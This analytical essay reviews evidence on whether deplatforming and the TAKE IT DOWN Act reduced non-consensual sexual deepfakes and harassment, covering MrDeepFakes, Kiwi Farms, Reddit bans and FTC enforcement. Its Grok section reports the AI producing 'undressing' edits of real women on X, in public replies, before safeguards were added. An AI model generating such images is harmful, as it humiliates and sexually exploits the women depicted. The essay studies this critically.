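Based on each category's total posts, the gap was about half of an average week's posts on Website A, a third on 4chan and just over a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" category. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity elsewhere and did not suppress it.

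### Did the closure cause the rise?

Most of the increase must have come from people other than MrDeepFakes's posters, such as former viewers who started posting or users of other sites. MrDeepFakes users had made 48,734 posts in the site's lifetime, or about 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than the 1,880 people who had ever posted pictures or videos on MrDeepFakes. The contributor comparison is rough, because anyone who had been silent for two months counted as newly active.

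On Website A, posts also began to rise above the synthetic control too early, in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a starting date of March 16, the date of a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but their measure of the break between the periods before and after grew eightfold, which fits a rise that started in March. They suggest that users were anticipating the US law or reacting to the British one.

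That is possible, but a better image generator released that spring could have had the same effect, because it would have increased posts of fakes but not posts in the comparison forums. Civitai also tightened its rules on April 23 and banned models of real people in May, so there were at least three shocks within a few weeks, and the study can't separate their effects.

The 4chan result is the largest in the table, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. The whole site was offline from April 14 to 25 and came back three days before the House vote, so the request board may simply have recovered faster than the others. Only nine comparison boards were good enough to use, so the best possible rank was first of ten. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count that rank as significant because no better one was possible, but it would not pass the usual 5 percent test.

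The data from Website B provide little evidence about real victims. Its "AI-generated" category can include pictures of invented people, and some of the increase may come from uploaders adopting the label, which the site introduced only recently. The "Fakes" category, which is for images altered to look like someone else, hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that uploaders may also have avoided the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" labels after the vote.

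The Act may have affected the comparison forums too, because it also covers real intimate images published without consent, and some of those forums may contain them. If it discouraged people from posting there, the synthetic control is too low and the gaps are too large.

Finally, post counts are a poor measure of abuse. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86 percent asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. But the figure of 3,294 includes every reply. Threads on the board averaged about 12 posts, so the increase may represent some 280 threads a week, about 240 of them asking for fakes. On the other two sites, people who reposted videos saved from MrDeepFakes would have raised the count without making anything new, though reposting also harms the people shown.

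The study provides good evidence that the vote and the closure together did not reduce activity on these three sites within five months. It can't show whether the Act's removal duty works, because platforms had until May 2026 to comply.

### Unanswered requests and private groups

Requests for fake images often go unfilled. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about AI-made sexual images and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, covering June 9 to November 21, 2025. Software labeled the 4chan posts and found 17,702 requests for an image, of which 62 (0.4 percent) received one in reply.

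The true share of requests answered is probably higher, since the software misses many replies and the paper's monthly figures don't add up to its total. But even if it were ten times higher, about 96 percent of requests would have gone unanswered. A rise in requests, like the one on the other 4chan board, may therefore mean a much smaller rise in images.

Some people who lose a source or get no answer learn to make the images themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted images, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those had previously dealt with someone who shared instructions or tools. Named users write less than 5 percent of the posts and are probably the most enthusiastic members, so they don't represent ordinary customers of nudify services well.

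Medeiros and colleagues also saw a brief spike in mentions of models and other tools in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban on models of real people may have driven it. The evidence is thin because their data start after the ban, with no normal period for comparison, and the spike came about two months after the ban.

Researchers found clearer signs that the law had influenced where people post. Longtime members directed others to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app that asks for no identifying information. One user said that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law", and another saved "more extreme" images for it. Counting only public posts would make this kind of move look like a decline in posting.

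### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment of individuals, lost several service providers within a few weeks in 2022. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had been collecting its posts for years, so they could measure the effect in *No Easy Way Out* (2023).

That August a forum member falsely reported a Canadian trans activist to the police as a murderer, and the activist started a campaign to get the forum's suppliers to drop it. Cloudflare withdrew its protection against attacks on September 3. A Russian competitor did the same two days later, and another protection company and a domain supplier followed on September 15. In October several large network operators refused to carry the forum's traffic. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

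Cloudflare's decision first brought the forum publicity. Searches for it rose sevenfold and visits to its addresses doubled for a day. Visitors then moved from one spare address to the next as each failed, while many members talked on Telegram. When the forum came back, users returned to its main address and the Telegram groups gradually went quiet. The main rival forum, Lolcow Farm, gained no significant activity, so users mostly waited for their old site instead of joining another.

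At the end of 2022, Kiwi Farms had about half its earlier posts, active users and traffic. About 87 percent of casual members left, compared with about half of the most active 9 percent, who had written 80 percent of the posts. The most active members who stayed posted only slightly less than before. Nearly 1,500 people joined, and for two weeks their posts were at least twice as toxic as usual, according to software that rates hostile language.

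Halving a harassment forum has some value, but it took many companies several months. The forum recovered from more interruptions in 2023, then operated mainly on the dark web from May to July. Vu and colleagues couldn't measure whether its members harassed fewer people.

The owner was the main reason the forum survived. He had copies of all its data, set up his own hosting company and built his own protection against attacks, while the operators of MrDeepFakes had lost data and gave up. His opponents lost interest before he did, posting nearly 900 tweets on August 25 and almost none by late September. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a site's suppliers is unlikely to work well unless someone also arrests, restrains or deters the people who run it.

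The forum could hardly replace Harica, a Greek company that is one of only two issuing certificates for dark-web addresses. Harica announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but postponed the decision a day later, partly because the forum had so few alternatives. Its support staff had received threats, along with a polite message making that point.

### Bans that did reduce activity

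Reddit's measures against two other communities had larger effects. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit restricted in 2020, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their loneliness, which Reddit banned in 2017. Leaders of both forums set up replacement websites and urged members to move there. The researchers compared 120 days on Reddit with 120 days on the new sites.

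Daily posts fell 55 percent from their earlier average in the pro-Trump community and 73 percent in the incel community. Both attracted fewer newcomers. Users whom the researchers matched by username across the old and new sites also posted less than before, and the most active quarter posted about a fourth as much. The remaining members of the pro-Trump community became more hostile, and their toxic posts about their favorite targets rose 42 percent. Toxicity in the incel community did not change significantly.

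Earlier studies of Reddit's 2015 bans, summarized by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, found that users who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech and that attempts to set up replacement forums there failed.

Horta Ribeiro worked on both this study and the deepfake one, and their results don't necessarily conflict. In the Reddit study he followed particular communities to their new sites, which measures how much of their audience they kept. In the deepfake study he measured other sites that were already running, which is closer to the market total, and that total can rise even when the audience a community keeps falls.

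Forums also depend on people who happen to find them. Someone browsing Reddit could come across r/Incels by accident, but would have to look for a separate website. Losing casual users probably limits deepfakes less, because a person who wants a fake nude is already looking for one and can get it from a nudify service without joining a community.

### Grok in January 2026

Some of the same people use mainstream tools when those tools allow it. Grok accounted for 13 percent of the AI model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues counted on 4chan in 2025. X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and added safeguards against "undressing" edits on January 14.

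The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between November 1, 2025 and April 1, 2026, most of them from the end of December to January 11. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Grok appeared to have stopped producing the images, though analysts could still open some that it had made in December.

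Public requests fell sharply, but the safeguards can't explain the whole fall. The surge coincided with the peak of news coverage and had largely passed by January 11, three days before X introduced the safeguards. Many people may have joined in because of the news and then lost interest. The best baseline is November, before the surge. If users also made about 15,000 requests that month, the March figure is a return to normal rather than a success for the safeguards.

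The count also covers only public posts on X, so it leaves out requests on Grok's own website and app, which stayed open to free users. Some users may also have gone to nudify services. ISD's traffic estimates for nudify sites cover December to March, so comparing the months could show whether visits rose as requests on X fell. A rise would not by itself show that users had moved from X, because the scandal also publicized the idea of nudifying images and could have drawn new users.

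The women would have benefited somewhat even if every user had moved to a nudify site, which can make the same picture but leaves the user to find somewhere to publish it. With Grok, users typically posted their requests under a woman's own photo, often in threads of increasingly vulgar demands, and Grok replied where her followers could see. ISD found that public humiliation was a common motive.

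### The removal duty in force

According to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, French authorities also seized cryptocurrency when US authorities used the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions against CFake and SOCFake in June 2026. Moving a site to a new web address does not recover seized funds.

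Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that host users' posts to offer a way to report intimate images published without consent, according to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Platforms must remove a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

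The week before the Take It Down Act's compliance deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Just after the deadline, it wrote to 12 nudify websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The FTC (2026) also takes online complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them.

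In its letter to nudify sites, the FTC objected that they gave people no process for requesting removal of images. The letter was a warning, not a formal finding that the sites had broken the law. A site could meet this objection by adding a removal form and still sell fake nudes. The duty to offer removal matters most for sites with public galleries, since a site that shows each picture only to the customer displays nothing for a victim to report. Minnesota's ban, by contrast, applies to the tool itself.

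The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Take It Down Act yet. In October, the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announced a December briefing on the Act for librarians, whom members of the public may ask for help. Nobody seems to have published how many removal requests platforms have received or how many they met within 48 hours.

The three sites in the deepfake study are likely to respond very differently. Website A has no formal way to request removal and uses suppliers connected with Belize, so an FTC penalty may be hard to collect. Website B generally removes material on request and keeps a list of more than 700 people and publishers whose material it won't host. 4chan accepts requests under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a report, and other users may have saved the images by then.

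Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro stopped counting in September 2025. If they extended their counts past May 2026, they could compare Website B, which mostly cooperates, with Website A, which doesn't. If fakes fell on B and rose by a similar amount on A, that would suggest the removal duty was moving the images to the site where victims have the least chance of getting them removed.
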